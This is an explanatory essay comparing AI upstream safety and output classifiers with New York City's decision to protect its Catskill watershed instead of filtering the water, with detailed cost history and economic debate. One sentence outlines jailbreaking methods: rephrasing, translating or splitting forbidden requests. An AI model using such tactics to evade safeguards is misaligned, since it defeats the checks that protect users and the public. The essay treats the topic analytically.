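# Upstream safety or output filtering in AI, compared with New York City's Catskill watershed

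## Cleaning the source or filtering the output

A city that takes its drinking water from rivers and reservoirs can keep it safe by protecting the land the water runs off, so that little dirt or disease reaches the reservoirs, or by building a plant to filter whatever arrives. New York City protects the land around its Catskill and Delaware reservoirs and has never built a filtration plant for them. These reservoirs provide about 90% of the city's daily supply, according to *The Future of Filtration Avoidance* (2026), a white paper from the city's Department of Environmental Protection. The case is the best-known example used to argue for paying to keep a source clean.

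The developer of a large language model, a program that learns from a huge body of text to write text of its own, has a choice that looks similar. It can clean the text and train the model to behave safely, or it can put separate checks around the finished model to block harmful requests and answers. The first approach is upstream safety, which covers everything a developer does for safety before it deploys a model. The second is output filtering, which covers the checks that run while people use the model, including, despite the name, checks on what users type. If New York was right to pay for its watershed, perhaps developers should pay for clean data and safer models before they pay for filters.

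Water is a common metaphor for data. Architecture & Governance's *Artificial Intelligence Is Only as Good as Your Data, Which Likely Sucks* compares filtering a town's water at the inflow pipe with repairing the factory that pollutes the river, and favors the repairs. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Swimming in the AI Data Lake* (2023) compares the text behind an AI system to a lake that a thirsty hiker can't see into or test. Both are about data quality. New York's case adds a price for each option and a regulator who decides whether the cheaper one is adequate.

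### How surface water becomes drinking water

A reservoir's watershed is the area of land that drains into it. Rain and melted snow run over this land into streams and reservoirs, picking up soil, germs, chemicals and toxins on the way. CDC's *How Water Treatment Works* explains that this is why water from lakes and rivers typically needs more treatment than groundwater.

A conventional treatment plant works in five steps. Staff add chemicals, often salts of aluminium or iron, that bind small particles together (coagulation). Gentle mixing turns the particles into heavier clumps (flocculation), which then sink (sedimentation). The clear water on top passes through filters of sand, gravel or charcoal, which remove parasites, bacteria and viruses (filtration). Finally, chlorine or a related chemical kills the remaining germs (disinfection), and a little of it stays in the water to protect it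 in the pipes. Ultraviolet light also disinfects well at the plant, but it does not protect the water after it leaves.

Source protection comes before all five steps. EPA's *Multiple Barrier Approach to Public Health Protection* (2006), a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, places barriers against contamination at the source, at treatment and at the tap. Ordinarily a city needs all of them. Since 1989, though, federal rules have let a city with a very clean source leave out filtration, on conditions that eCFR's *Criteria for avoiding filtration* sets out in full:

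- A city that tests for fecal coliforms, bacteria that point to human or animal waste, must find no more than 20 per 100 millilitres in at least 90% of measurements over six months.
- Turbidity, or cloudiness, may not exceed 5 units on the standard scale, except in a few unusual and unpredictable events.
- The city must show that it can control every human activity in the watershed that might harm the water's microbiological quality, either because it owns the land or because it has written agreements with those who do.
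- Inspectors must visit every year.

A system that fails any one of the federal criteria must have filtration in place within 18 months.

When the regulator decides that a city meets the conditions, it issues a filtration avoidance determination. New York received its first in 1993. The city skips filtration, a large and expensive step, but NYC DEP still routinely disinfects the whole Catskill and Delaware supply with chlorine and ultraviolet light, the last step in treatment. It has also used alum, an aluminium coagulant, a dozen times since 1987 to settle muddy water from one of the Catskill reservoirs.

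### How a language model reaches its users

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into stages, from data to updates after release. Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the internet, and cleaning it. They may record where the data came from, under what terms, and what they did to it (data provenance). They may also remove chosen material so the model does not learn it (data filtering). For example, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

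In pretraining, which comes next, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. With each batch, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Mistakes in the data are therefore slow and expensive to fix. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that bad curation may show only at the end of a long run. The developer may then have to start again.

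A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, harmful or not. Post-training gives it more definite habits. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then rewards some of its outputs and penalises others, often based on human ratings. If the model learns to refuse a request this way, the refusal comes from its weights and doesn't depend on an outside check.

Many developers both filter the data and train for safety afterwards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data. They then trained a separate safety model from the pretrained one, using data about the principles it should follow. They combined this safety model with a more generally capable one by distillation, in which one model learns from others that act as its teachers.

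The public rarely uses the bare model. The developer adds a chat window, perhaps web access, and often filters. A typical filter is a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden. It can screen requests before they reach the main model, or answers before they reach the user. Filters are separate from the model, as Anthropic showed when it released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has added safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Developers can also change a filter after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained a classifier to reduce false refusals, in which harmless requests are blocked.

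Filters of this kind depend on who runs the model. A developer can keep the weights closed, on computers it controls, so that every request can pass through its checks. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it without the developer's filters. Bengio and colleagues note that releasing the weights is irreversible, since nobody can recall all the copies.

### What corresponds to what

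| Water supply | Language model |
|---|---|
| Land and streams of the watershed | Web pages, books, code and other sources of training data |
| Buying land, upgrading sewage works | Choosing, tracing and filtering training data |
| No counterpart | Post-training, which changes how the model responds |
| Filtration plant | Classifiers on requests and answers |
| Disinfection of all water, filtered or not | No clear counterpart |
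| Sampling against legal limits | Safety tests before and after release, mostly without fixed numerical limits |
| Filtration avoidance determination | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | Users who try to defeat the safeguards |
| No counterpart | Open-weight copies beyond the developer's control |

The largest gap in the comparison is post-training, which has no equivalent in water supply. A city can keep parasites out of a reservoir or remove them later, but it cannot make the water resist them. "Cleaning the source" therefore describes AI only loosely, because much of a developer's upstream work is done on the model after it has absorbed the data.

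The row on training data is also less exact than it looks. A parasite in a glass of water is the same parasite that entered the stream, but a model learns patterns from its training text and composes something new. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an unsolved question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved as benign. Contaminants are also harder to define in training data. Nobody wants a parasite in their water, but a virology paper may help a vaccine researcher as well as someone planning an attack.

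Unlike water drinkers, who do not try to get contaminants from the tap, some users of language models try to get forbidden output. They rephrase a forbidden request, translate it or break it into innocent-looking pieces, a practice known as jailbreaking.

### Three meanings of "upstream"

In the comparison with New York, "upstream" means anything the developer does to the data or the model before deployment. That includes data filtering, although it sometimes uses the same tools as output filtering. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety called the Columbia Convening, describes similar classifiers being used for both. A developer might run a small, fast classifier on live traffic and a slower, more capable one offline to clean the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model.

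Safety engineers sometimes use "upstream" to mean the general safety of a model, including any risk controls its developer can introduce, and "downstream" to mean safety in a particular context of use, such as a hospital ward. Under these definitions, a developer's own output filter would count as upstream.

Economists use "upstream" and "downstream" for positions in a supply chain. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025), the upstream firms are the few that build general-purpose models, and the downstream firms adapt those models and sell the result. For example, Harvey and Thomson Reuters fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data and sell the resulting legal assistants to attorneys. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes safety work at both levels. One of its examples is a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers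 unqualified legal advice about cancelled bookings. If the agency trains the chatbot not to do this before putting it online, the work is downstream in the economists' sense, but it is still upstream safety if "upstream" means before deployment.

### The argument in five premises

The case for paying for the source first rests on five claims, which apply to a reservoir and to a model alike:

1. The upstream measure delivers the same protection as the filter.
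2. Without the upstream measure, the payer would have to buy the filter.
3. The upstream measure costs less over the time it lasts.
4. Whoever pays for the upstream measure keeps the saving.
5. Someone can check the state of the source, and can add a filter in time if it worsens.

"The same protection" in the first premise has to mean protection against the same harms, to the same standard. A developer would achieve this if a model trained well on clean data, but with no output filter, gave harmful help no more often than an ordinary model with a filter.

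The cheaper option saves money only if the second premise holds. A federal rule required New York to filter its water unless it qualified for the exception, so by qualifying it could avoid the cost of a plant. A developer doesn't avoid the cost of a filter by cleaning its data if it would never have bought one, or if it buys one anyway. It may still have good reasons to clean the data, but it would be paying for extra safety rather than saving money.

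The costs in the third premise have to be counted over the whole period of service, because the two options spread them differently. A filtration plant takes a large sum to build and more money every year to run. Watershed protection is also a continuing expense, and New York has spent or committed about $2.9 billion on it since the mid-1990s. In AI, developers do most upstream safety work before release, once for each new model, while a filter uses computing power on every request it checks. The total costs therefore depend on how much people use the model and how soon a successor replaces it.

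Suppose, using invented figures, that a filter would cost 100 over the period and source protection 40. Protecting the source saves the payer 60 if it makes the filter unnecessary, but brings the total to 140 if both are needed. If there is a one-in-four chance that the source goes bad and the payer has to buy the filter later at full price, the expected cost is 40 plus 25, or 65, which is still less than 100. In general, if U is the cost of the upstream measure, F the cost of the filter and p the chance of needing the filter later, protecting the source is cheaper on average when U < (1 − p)F. This formula covers only money, so it leaves out any harm people suffer after the source fails and before the filter starts to work.

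The fourth premise concerns who gets the saving, which that arithmetic doesn't show. New York's water customers pay for the watershed programme and would have paid for the plant, so a cheaper programme means lower bills for the same people. If the saving went to somebody else, the payer would have much less reason to spend, however large the saving was.

The fifth premise allows a city to leave the plant unbuilt without betting that its reservoirs will stay clean. NYC DEP collected more than 36,000 water samples in 2025 and ran more than 577,000 analyses on them. The city's current determination also requires it to keep a conceptual design for a Catskill and Delaware filtration plant, and the department thinks it increasingly likely that the city will eventually need the plant. A developer would be in the same position only if its tests would reveal that a model was less safe than it had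 believed, and if it could put a working filter in front of every copy in use before serious harm followed.

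## What New York City did in the Catskills and what it cost

New York's choice dates from 1989, when EPA issued the Surface Water Treatment Rule. The rule required each supplier to filter its water, the expensive option, unless it earned an exception, and AI law could copy this design.

The city was then using almost 1.4 billion gallons of water a day and filtering none of it. Since the 19th century, it had protected its sources with sanitary codes that restricted bathing, livestock and industrial waste near the water. Railroads had to close the toilets on trains passing the Croton reservoir. When the city built its Catskill reservoirs in the early 1900s, it bought belts of land around them, planted thousands of trees and built some of the first sewage works in upstate New York.

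Aggarwala (2024), who then headed NYC DEP, explained to the city council in *Testimony of Rohit T. Aggarwala* how the department had split the water supply in two. Water from both the old Croton reservoirs near the city and the Catskill and Delaware reservoirs met the rule's health standards. But so many people lived around the Croton reservoirs that the department did not expect to control future pollution there. It chose to filter the Croton water, about a tenth of the supply, and to seek a waiver for the rest.

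EPA granted the city its first filtration avoidance determination in January 1993. The city still had to prepare in case watershed protection failed. The determination required pilot tests and design work for a filtration plant, according to Herzner, Becker and colleagues in *Planning for Treatment of the World's Largest Drinking Water Supply*.

### The bargain with the towns

To keep the waiver, the city had to show that it controlled what happened on land where other people lived and farmed. In 1990 it published draft watershed regulations that would have restricted many activities that might pollute streams and reservoirs. Residents feared for their local economy. They also had older grievances, because state laws had let the city take upstate land for its reservoirs by compulsory purchase. The towns west of the Hudson River formed a coalition to oppose the regulations.

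By 1996 EPA was unwilling to renew the waiver without further assurance that the city could sustain its programme, so New York State brought the parties together to negotiate. In January 1997 the city, the state, EPA, the watershed communities and several environmental groups signed a Memorandum of Agreement. The city got its regulations and could buy land, but only from willing sellers. The towns got money for sewage works and economic development, and local organisations would run many of the programmes. The agreement aimed for both clean water and thriving upstate communities, and the city has paid for both since then.

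Every later determination is based on that agreement. EPA issued new determinations in 1997, 2002 and 2007, the last for ten years. The state health department then took over as regulator. It issued the current determination in 2017 and revised it in 2022 (New York State Department of Health, *New York City Filtration Avoidance Determination*). The next is due in 2027. The city's duty to plan for a filtration plant has become lighter. According to The Driller's *NYC May Be Exempt From Rule*, the 1997 determination required a final design, and EPA later proposed dropping that requirement. The city now has to keep only a conceptual design.

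### What the money bought

By 2020 the city had spent $2.5 billion on the programme, or about $100 million a year since 1997, according to the National Academies' *Review of the New York City Watershed Protection Program* (2020). The National Academies, the leading US scientific advisory body, carried out the evaluation at NYC DEP's request. By NYC DEP's count, spending and commitments had reached about $2.9 billion by April 2026. Neither total appears to be adjusted for inflation.

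The department counts nearly 10,000 separate projects, including:

- upgrades to more than 50 sewage treatment plants;
- repairs to more than 7,100 septic systems, the buried tanks that treat waste from homes without a sewer;
- nearly 550 projects on streams, mostly to stop banks eroding and muddying the water;
- pollution plans for farms covering more than 128,000 acres;
- more than 200 projects to manage stormwater;
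- the preservation of more than 190,000 acres of land.

Farmers join voluntarily, and about 90% of the large farms in the watershed take part. The city pays for an assessment of each farm and then helps pay for measures that keep manure and other pollutants out of streams. Most of the land the city bought was already clean, and buying it prevented building that might have polluted the water later. Aggarwala said the city had bought 155,000 acres since 1997, on top of the 78,000 it acquired when it built the reservoirs, and now owned more land in the watershed than its five boroughs cover.

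The city also pays property tax upstate, which came to $165 million in the year before Aggarwala's testimony, more than the programme's average annual cost. Much of that must be for reservoirs and dams that the city would own anyway, but the tax on the newer land is a lasting cost of buying it.

New York City committed at least as much money to sewage as to land in the two years for which a detailed breakdown exists. *Drilling for Natural Gas in the Catskills* (2009), by the city's non-partisan Independent Budget Office, shows that the city committed $337.7 million to avoiding filtration in fiscal years 2008 and 2009. Sewage treatment plants were the largest item, at $104.9 million, followed by land at $84.9 million. Together with sewers, septic systems and stormwater, the plants made up just over half of the total. Much of the programme was therefore ordinary engineering in an upstream location,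 which is one reason people dispute whether it was an investment in nature.

NYC DEP identified waterbirds as a significant source of fecal bacteria in the Kensico reservoir, where Catskill and Delaware water combines before flowing to the city. In December 1993 it began a programme to manage the birds. The department says it couldn't meet the federal bacteria limit without the programme.

### How well it worked

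The National Academies concluded that the programme had largely succeeded in maintaining or improving water quality. The clearest evidence comes from the sewage plants, because engineers can measure their discharge before and after an upgrade. After the city upgraded all 42 plants west of the Hudson, the phosphorus they released into streams fell by more than 90%. Phosphorus feeds algae, which can make water toxic or foul-tasting.

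For pollution that washes off fields and roads, the evidence is much weaker. The farm programme counted participants and plans but did not regularly measure the water. Phosphorus in farm soils around one reservoir did fall, but slowly. NYC DEP admits that it has relied more on anecdotes and indirect measures for this kind of work. It is also unclear what would have happened without the money, since forest already covered 72 to 93% of the land around each of the six main reservoirs. The land has stayed forested, which the National Academies attribute to both the programme and weak markets for farm and forest products. There is good evidence that the water remained clean enough, but not of how much each part of the $2.9 billion contributed.

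The review also found that the city had already taken many of the most effective steps, and that further ones would probably cost more and achieve less. The committee advised spending less on land and more on farms, septic systems and forestry, because it judged that buying more land added little to water quality and was hurting the towns.

NYC DEP has partly followed this advice. Aggarwala (2025) announced in *The Preliminary Budget for Fiscal Year 2026* that the department would stop buying land far from the reservoirs so that it could concentrate on the land beside them, which is more important and more expensive.

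### The treatment that remains

Doing without a filtration plant cost more than the $2.9 billion for protection at the source. In 2001 EPA directed the city to build an ultraviolet disinfection plant as part of its filtration avoidance programme, according to *New York City Opens New Ultra-Violet Drinking Water Disinfection Plant*, by the environmental group NRDC. The plant started up in 2012 and can treat 2.4 billion gallons a day, according to the National Academies' history of the system. Its cost does not seem to be included in the $2.9 billion.

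The city also adds chlorine, and after severe storms it has had to do so earlier in the water's route than usual. In 2011 two hurricanes, Irene and Lee, washed so much waste into the reservoirs that 8.7% of samples from the Delaware supply exceeded the bacteria threshold over six months, and the city would have broken the rule at 10%. For about six weeks it chlorinated water on its way to the reservoirs nearest the city and removed the chlorine before the water flowed into them.

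The city occasionally adds alum to the water, which is the first step in conventional filtration, and a reservoir serves as the settling tank. NYC DEP has tried to use less alum by drawing water from different reservoirs and depths, and it can now blend Delaware water into the Catskill aqueduct when the Catskill water is muddy. But it also upgraded its alum equipment in 2023, and it wants to keep its alum permits for the worst storms, which climate change is likely to make more frequent.

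The next large expense is a $1.9 billion, two-mile tunnel between Kensico and the ultraviolet plant, described in NYC DEP's *New York City Department of Environmental Protection Breaks Ground*. The tunnel would let the city close other parts of the system for inspection and repair, and would give it another way to respond when a storm spoils the water. In November 2026 the project still lacked zoning variances from Mount Pleasant, whose zoning board had asked for more information, according to Katz (2026), in *NYC DEP seeks zoning variances from Mount Pleasant in $1.9B water project*.

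Counting all of this tunnel as a cost of avoiding filtration would be unfair. The city would probably want a second route from Kensico whether or not it filtered the water, because its chosen site for a filtration plant is near the ultraviolet plant.

### What the filtration plant would have cost

The city never built the plant, so its cost is known only from estimates. The New York City Independent Budget Office's *The Impact of Catskill/Delaware Filtration on Residential Water and Sewer Charges* gives those from 2000, and the office's later report on gas drilling gives those from 2007 and 2009. Aggarwala gave the 2024 range at a council hearing, which citymeetings.nyc's *Potential cost and logistics of building a filtration plant* (2024) transcribes. The vaguer wording of 2026 comes from *Testimony of Lisa Garcia* (2026), by a later head of the department.

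| Date | Who made the estimate | Construction | Running costs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | NYC DEP | $2.74 billion | About $100 million |
| 2000 | Mayor's budget office | $6 billion | None given |
| 2007 | New York State's environment department | $8–10 billion | None given |
| 2009 | Mayor's budget office | $6–8 billion | None given |
| 2009 | NYC DEP | About $10 billion | About $100 million (source not stated) |
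| 2024 | Aggarwala | $20 billion, perhaps $40 billion | None given |
| 2026 | Garcia | "Billions" | "Hundreds of millions" |

In 2000 the highest estimate of the filtration plant's cost was more than twice the lowest. The New York City Independent Budget Office explained that nobody had built a plant of this size, that the filtration technology was relatively new, and that lawsuits or construction delays could add to the cost. It used $4 billion in its own calculations, roughly halfway between the two estimates.

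Inflation accounts for some of the later rise. The budget office assumed in 2009 that construction would run from 2015 to 2025, and adjusting for prices at the midpoint raised the figure from $10 billion to $12.3 billion. The size of the plant matters too. People in the city and nearby towns used 1.31 billion gallons on an average day in 1999, but Aggarwala's figure was for a plant able to handle about 2 billion, enough for the busiest hour of the morning. The city is studying whether it could smooth out that peak, or build smaller plants further upstream where land and construction cost less.

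The 2024 range is the least reliable. Aggarwala scaled it up from a plant in Portland, Oregon, which had recently lost its own waiver and was building capacity for 135 million gallons a day at about $2 billion. At the same cost per gallon, a plant for 2 billion gallons a day would cost about $30 billion. The Portland Water Bureau's *Land Use Process A Primary Driver Of Filtration Project Delays* (2026) has since raised the Portland estimate to $2.56 billion, which scales to $38 billion. But this method assumes no savings from building a plant fifteen times as large. Aggarwala was also encouraged to give a big number. James Gennaro, the council member who asked for it, said the purpose was "to scare everybody" into keeping the waiver.

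Aggarwala's range still appears to be the latest public figure. The April 2026 white paper contains no estimate and lists completing one among the department's tasks.

The Croton plant is a better guide because the city built it. The estimate was $687 million when the government ordered the plant, and the city's budget office put it at about $900 million in 2000. During construction, ENR's *Digging In To Deliver Clean Water* put the cost at $2.8 billion, and Circle of Blue's *Big Water Projects in the Big Apple* put it at $3.2 billion. The plant opened in 2015. WNYC's *Nearly 30 Years and $3.5 Billion Later* put the final cost at $3.5 billion, about five times the first estimate.

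The Croton plant can filter 290 million gallons a day, about a seventh of what Aggarwala had in mind for the larger system, yet it cost more than NYC DEP estimated in 2000 for filtering all the Catskill and Delaware water. Scaling Croton's cost in proportion to capacity gives about $24 billion for the larger plant. This isn't an engineering estimate either, and Croton had unusual difficulties, such as a site dug into a Bronx park with a golf driving range on top. But the figures from 2000 now look much too low.

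Annual costs give a fairer comparison than totals. Using the 2009 assumptions, the New York City Independent Budget Office expected the plant to cost about $830 million in debt payments and another $155 million in operating costs in 2026. Watershed protection has averaged about $100 million a year. Even if the plant had cost half as much, protecting the watershed instead would have saved the city several hundred million dollars a year.

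The saving per household is more modest. The same analysis found that a plant would add $367, or 9.6%, to the average single-family water and sewer bill by 2026. The 2000 report, which assumed a $4 billion plant, had predicted a 13% increase by 2018.

According to both reports, a filtration plant would not replace much of the watershed spending. In the 2009 analysis, any saving from protecting less land would be small, and the plant's upkeep would probably cancel it out. If that is right, New York's choice was whether to filter the water in addition to protecting the watershed. The waiver would then have saved the full cost of the plant, and the city would have spent some of the $2.9 billion even without the waiver.

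### The by-product problem

NYC DEP wrote its April 2026 white paper to prepare for the next determination. The department thinks filtration is increasingly likely but wants to delay it for as long as possible.

The original threats are reasonably well controlled. The water has never broken the limit on fecal bacteria, and since 2000 it has exceeded the turbidity limit of 5 units only three times, twice for less than an hour. The most immediate danger now comes from the chlorine used to disinfect the water.

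Water from a forest contains organic matter, the dissolved remains of leaves, soil and algae. Chlorine reacts with this matter as well as with germs, and regulators limit some of the resulting chemicals, known as disinfection by-products, because they are harmful. Averaged over a year and across 20 test sites, the city's water may contain no more than 80 micrograms per litre of trihalomethanes and 60 of haloacetic acids. The city must stay below both limits to keep its waiver.

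The amount of byproducts formed when chlorine reacts with organic matter depends on how much of each is present, the temperature, and how long the water spends in the pipes, since the reaction continues all the way to the tap. Storms wash in more organic matter, along with bacteria that require more chlorine, so more byproducts form.

The city's average across the whole system has always met the limits. A second rule applies the same limits to each test site separately, and the city broke this rule for haloacetic acids in late 2021 and early 2022, after heavy rain fell on snow. The city kept its waiver because the second rule is not one of the conditions for avoiding filtration, but repeated violations could lead the regulator to order a filtration plant.

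New rules against germs may make it harder for the city to limit chlorine by-products. The water must now contain at least 0.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre where it enters the distribution system, but only a detectable trace beyond that. EPA may propose a minimum of 0.2 or more throughout the pipes. To have that much left at the far end, the city would need to add more chlorine at the start or along the way, and either would produce more by-products. Extra ultraviolet light at the plant can replace some of the chlorine, but not the part that protects the water in the pipes.

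The specialists whom NYC DEP consulted disagree about whether protecting land would help. The programme originally targeted sewage, manure and mud, not natural organic matter. Forests, wetlands and soils release this matter, so even an uninhabited, wooded watershed would supply the raw material for by-products. The department is acquiring equipment to trace where the organic matter comes from, which might show whether managing the land differently could reduce it.

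Treatment looks more certain. In laboratory tests, alum greatly reduced the potential for by-products in water from two smaller reservoirs east of the Hudson. The department also wants to test ozone, a gas that reacts with organic matter. Either might postpone filtration, but the city would then be treating its water more heavily.

### The panel's verdict and the 2027 renewal

The department asked 11 outside experts to check its reasoning. They found the waiver "viable, defensible, and in the public interest" and called continued filtration avoidance the best long-term strategy for the city. They agreed that by-products, especially haloacetic acids, were the most likely reason the city would lose the waiver in the near term. In 2020, the National Academies had ranked organic matter third among the pollutants, behind turbidity and phosphorus.

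The panel also supported buying land, especially along streams and in floodplains and wetlands, and called it a cornerstone of the programme. This conflicts less with the National Academies' advice than it seems to, because the 2020 review had also recommended shifting money towards streamside land. The panel was more doubtful about by-products. It warned that protecting the watershed might not be enough as the climate changes and rules tighten, and asked the city to measure how its existing programmes affect organic matter.

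NYC DEP chose the panel and supplied its background documents, and one member works for Riverkeeper, an environmental group that took part in the 1997 agreement. Even so, the panel thought the department had probably understated several risks, and it noted that the department had never worked out how much each past measure had reduced the risk of losing the waiver. The experts judged whether the city could keep meeting the conditions, but they weren't asked to compare the cost of the programme with that of a plant, so their verdict deserves less weight on cost.

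They also thought it highly likely that the city would need filtration, or some equivalent treatment, in the long run. On that view, the city has postponed the plant, perhaps by many decades, and its saving comes from paying later. The delay is valuable, but the price of the plant has risen in the meantime.

Postponing the plant also creates a timing problem, because no one could build it within the 18-month federal deadline. The city's budget office allowed three years for design and review and ten for construction, and EPA gave Portland ten years for a much smaller plant. The panel therefore wants the city to set triggers in advance, such as a sustained rise in haloacetic acids, that would start formal planning before any limit is broken. It also suggests a small demonstration plant, treating at most half a million gallons a day, to train staff and test equipment on different mixtures of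 the city's water.

NYC DEP announced the panel's findings in *Leading Scientists say New York City On Track* (2026), where it also said it was beginning formal talks with the state on another ten-year waiver. No draft appears to be public yet. EPA expects to propose its new rules on chlorine and by-products in summer 2027, so the city and the state may have to agree on the waiver before they know which limits will apply.

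## Natural capital and avoided cost as measures of value

New York saves money by postponing a filtration plant, perhaps permanently. In the late 1990s economists interpreted the case more boldly, treating the watershed as an asset in which the city had invested and using the price of the unbuilt plant to show the return.

Economists call land, water and living systems natural capital when they treat them as a stock that yields useful services over time and needs upkeep. Heal (1999), in *Valuing Ecosystem Services*, explains how economists would value such a stock. They estimate the worth of each service it will provide, reduce the value of later services to allow for interest, and add up the results. At 5% interest, $100 set aside today becomes $105 in a year, so a service worth $105 next year is worth $100 now.

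### The claim that made the case famous

In "Economic returns from the biosphere" (*Nature*, 1998), the Columbia University economists Graciela Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal compared two ways for New York City to deal with its worsening water quality. The city could build a filtration plant for $6–8 billion and run it for $300–500 million a year, or it could spend $1–1.5 billion over ten years on reducing pollution in the watershed. They estimated that protecting the watershed would give an internal rate of return (the interest rate at which an investment just breaks even) of 90 to 170% and pay for itself in four to seven years. These figures are as reported by Laurans and Aoubid (2012), who traced how the story spread, in *L’économie au secours de la biodiversité ?*.

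The two results are inconsistent if the return is annual, because an investment that earned 90% a year in even instalments would repay itself in little more than a year. It is also somewhat unclear what the $6–8 billion covered. The National Research Council's *Valuing Ecosystem Services* (2005) cites the same article but treats the range as including both building and running the plant.

Heal was more careful a year later. He put the full cost of the plant, including operation and eventual replacement, at $9 billion "for simplicity", subtracted $1.5 billion for the watershed, and concluded that the conservation policy had made the city $7.5 billion richer. But he would not call $9 billion the value of the watershed itself. The city had never chosen to pay that much, and a plant would not have replaced the land's carbon storage or wildlife habitat.

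Chichilnisky and Heal also proposed raising money by selling shares in a watershed, according to Down To Earth's *Price of nature*. Investors would be repaid partly from what the city saved by not needing a treatment plant. Because an avoided expense brings in no cash, the city would still have had to collect the investors' return from its water customers, though it could have charged them less than the plant would have cost.

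Over the next decade or so, the World Bank, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and many academic authors cited New York as a model without repeating Heal's caution, and their figures varied from one account to the next.

### Sagoff's objection and the evidence

The philosopher Mark Sagoff attacked the popular account of the Catskills in *On the value of natural ecosystems: The Catskills parable* (2002) and later called it "a fiction or fabrication" in *On the Economic Value of Ecosystem Services* (2008). According to that account, the water had deteriorated, nature had been purifying it, and the city compared the costs before paying to restore that service.

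Sagoff was right that the water had not deteriorated. Laurans and Aoubid checked official reports and found that EPA had described only a risk of decline, while the city's own tests showed that the Catskill and Delaware water met the standards. But the risk was real. More people were moving into the watershed, which already had about 30,000 septic systems and 41 sewage treatment plants, and the neighboring Croton supply had declined under similar pressure. New York was therefore paying mainly to prevent damage rather than to repair it.

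The claim that nature purified the water is only partly true. Sagoff points out that some 350 species of vertebrates live in the region and that the city has chlorinated its water since the 1920s, partly to kill the germs in their waste. The best evidence for his view is the Kensico reservoir, where the city has always met the federal bacteria limit but would exceed it if it stopped keeping wild birds away. Every week a contractor for NYC DEP searches the ground near the point where the city tests for compliance and removes any droppings. In 2023–24, small perching birds, mostly swallows, accounted for 78% of the droppings found, Canada geese for 12% and deer for 6%.

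But Sagoff goes too far when he says that people in the watershed need septic systems "because nature will not treat their sewage for them". A septic system releases its wastewater into soil and, according to the National Research Council, works badly if the soil is saturated. The council also describes how plants and soil along streams take up nutrients before they reach the water. So the land does some cleaning, but it probably helps more by having few houses on it. That benefit comes from owning the land or regulating its use, and has little to do with how healthy the forest is.

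The city spent much of the money on pipes, tanks and treatment plants. Laurans and Aoubid estimated that payments for ecosystem services made up 27 to 44% of the programme's budget, depending on the source. They counted every farm subsidy as such a payment, which they thought probably inflated the share. The rest paid for infrastructure, enforcement, local economic development, education and research. A better sewage plant reduces what enters a stream without relying on an ecosystem. The city also increased the share of the watershed it controlled through purchases and similar agreements from 3.5% in 1996 to 14.9% in 2011.

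Laurans and Aoubid could not find a proper economic analysis behind New York's decision to protect the watershed. Different authors date it to 1992, 1993 or 1996. The detailed model of the filtration plant became public only in 2002, long after the city had chosen, and the watershed budget came from negotiations with the towns, without any estimate of how much protection the water needed. The law had already limited the city to two options, and since one seemed to cost about six times as much as the other, a rough calculation was enough. In their view, the economic case mostly served to justify the decision afterwards.

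The calculation was rough, but the large gap between the annual costs of the plant and the programme suggests that it was right. Sagoff's critique weakens the claim that New York put a price on nature and then bought it much more than it weakens the claim that the city met a legal standard cheaply.

The printed reply to Sagoff, *Letter to the Editor* (Edesess, 2002), came from the chairman of the Rocky Mountain Institute, an environmental research group. It agreed that people had misunderstood the Catskills, but conceded more than it needed to by concluding that economics could not settle such disputes. Edesess's example was a quarrel between people who want wilderness without snowmobiles and people who want to see it by snowmobile. Politics may be the only way to settle that quarrel, but New York had to meet a fixed standard for drinking water, and economics can address which of two methods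 costs less. Reason's *Does Nature Have Economic Value?* accepted Sagoff's correction about the Catskills but objected to his wider argument that nature's services are mostly too plentiful to command a price, because water is scarce in particular places even if the world has plenty.

### Avoided cost, avoided damage and willingness to pay

The $9 billion is an avoided cost, meaning spending that a measure makes unnecessary. People often treat this as the measure's benefit, but economists have at least two other ways to value it, which can give very different answers. Avoided damage is the harm that would have happened without the measure, such as illness and lost wages. Willingness to pay is the most that the people who benefit would give up to have the measure.

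In a hypothetical small town, the law requires filtering the water at $10 million a year unless the town protects the source, which works equally well and costs $3 million a year. With neither, illness would cost residents $4 million a year in medical bills and lost work. They would pay up to $6 million a year to prevent this, because illness is also unpleasant. The avoided cost is $10 million, the avoided damage $4 million and the willingness to pay $6 million. Protecting the source saves the town $7 million a year, but the clean source is not worth $10 million to residents, because they would not have paid that much for filtration without the law.

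Whether willingness to pay is the proper measure of value depends on what people have a right to. The National Research Council uses the example of a lake polluted with PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. If the public had a right to a clean lake, the proper measure is the compensation people would accept for losing it, and if not, the measure is what they would pay to get one.

Value also depends on whether the question is about a whole watershed or a few more acres of it. In *The Economic Value of Ecosystem Services*, Sagoff (2009) discusses an estimate that dung beetles save the American cattle industry $380 million a year. He argues that this total has no bearing on conservation unless something threatens the beetles and nature has no equally cheap substitute, since nobody would pay for one more beetle. Luck and colleagues, the ecologists he was criticising, replied that a plentiful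 service may not stay plentiful, and that some drugs given to cattle already harm the beetles. Their reply is a good reason to monitor a service, but it doesn't show that every additional unit is worth buying.

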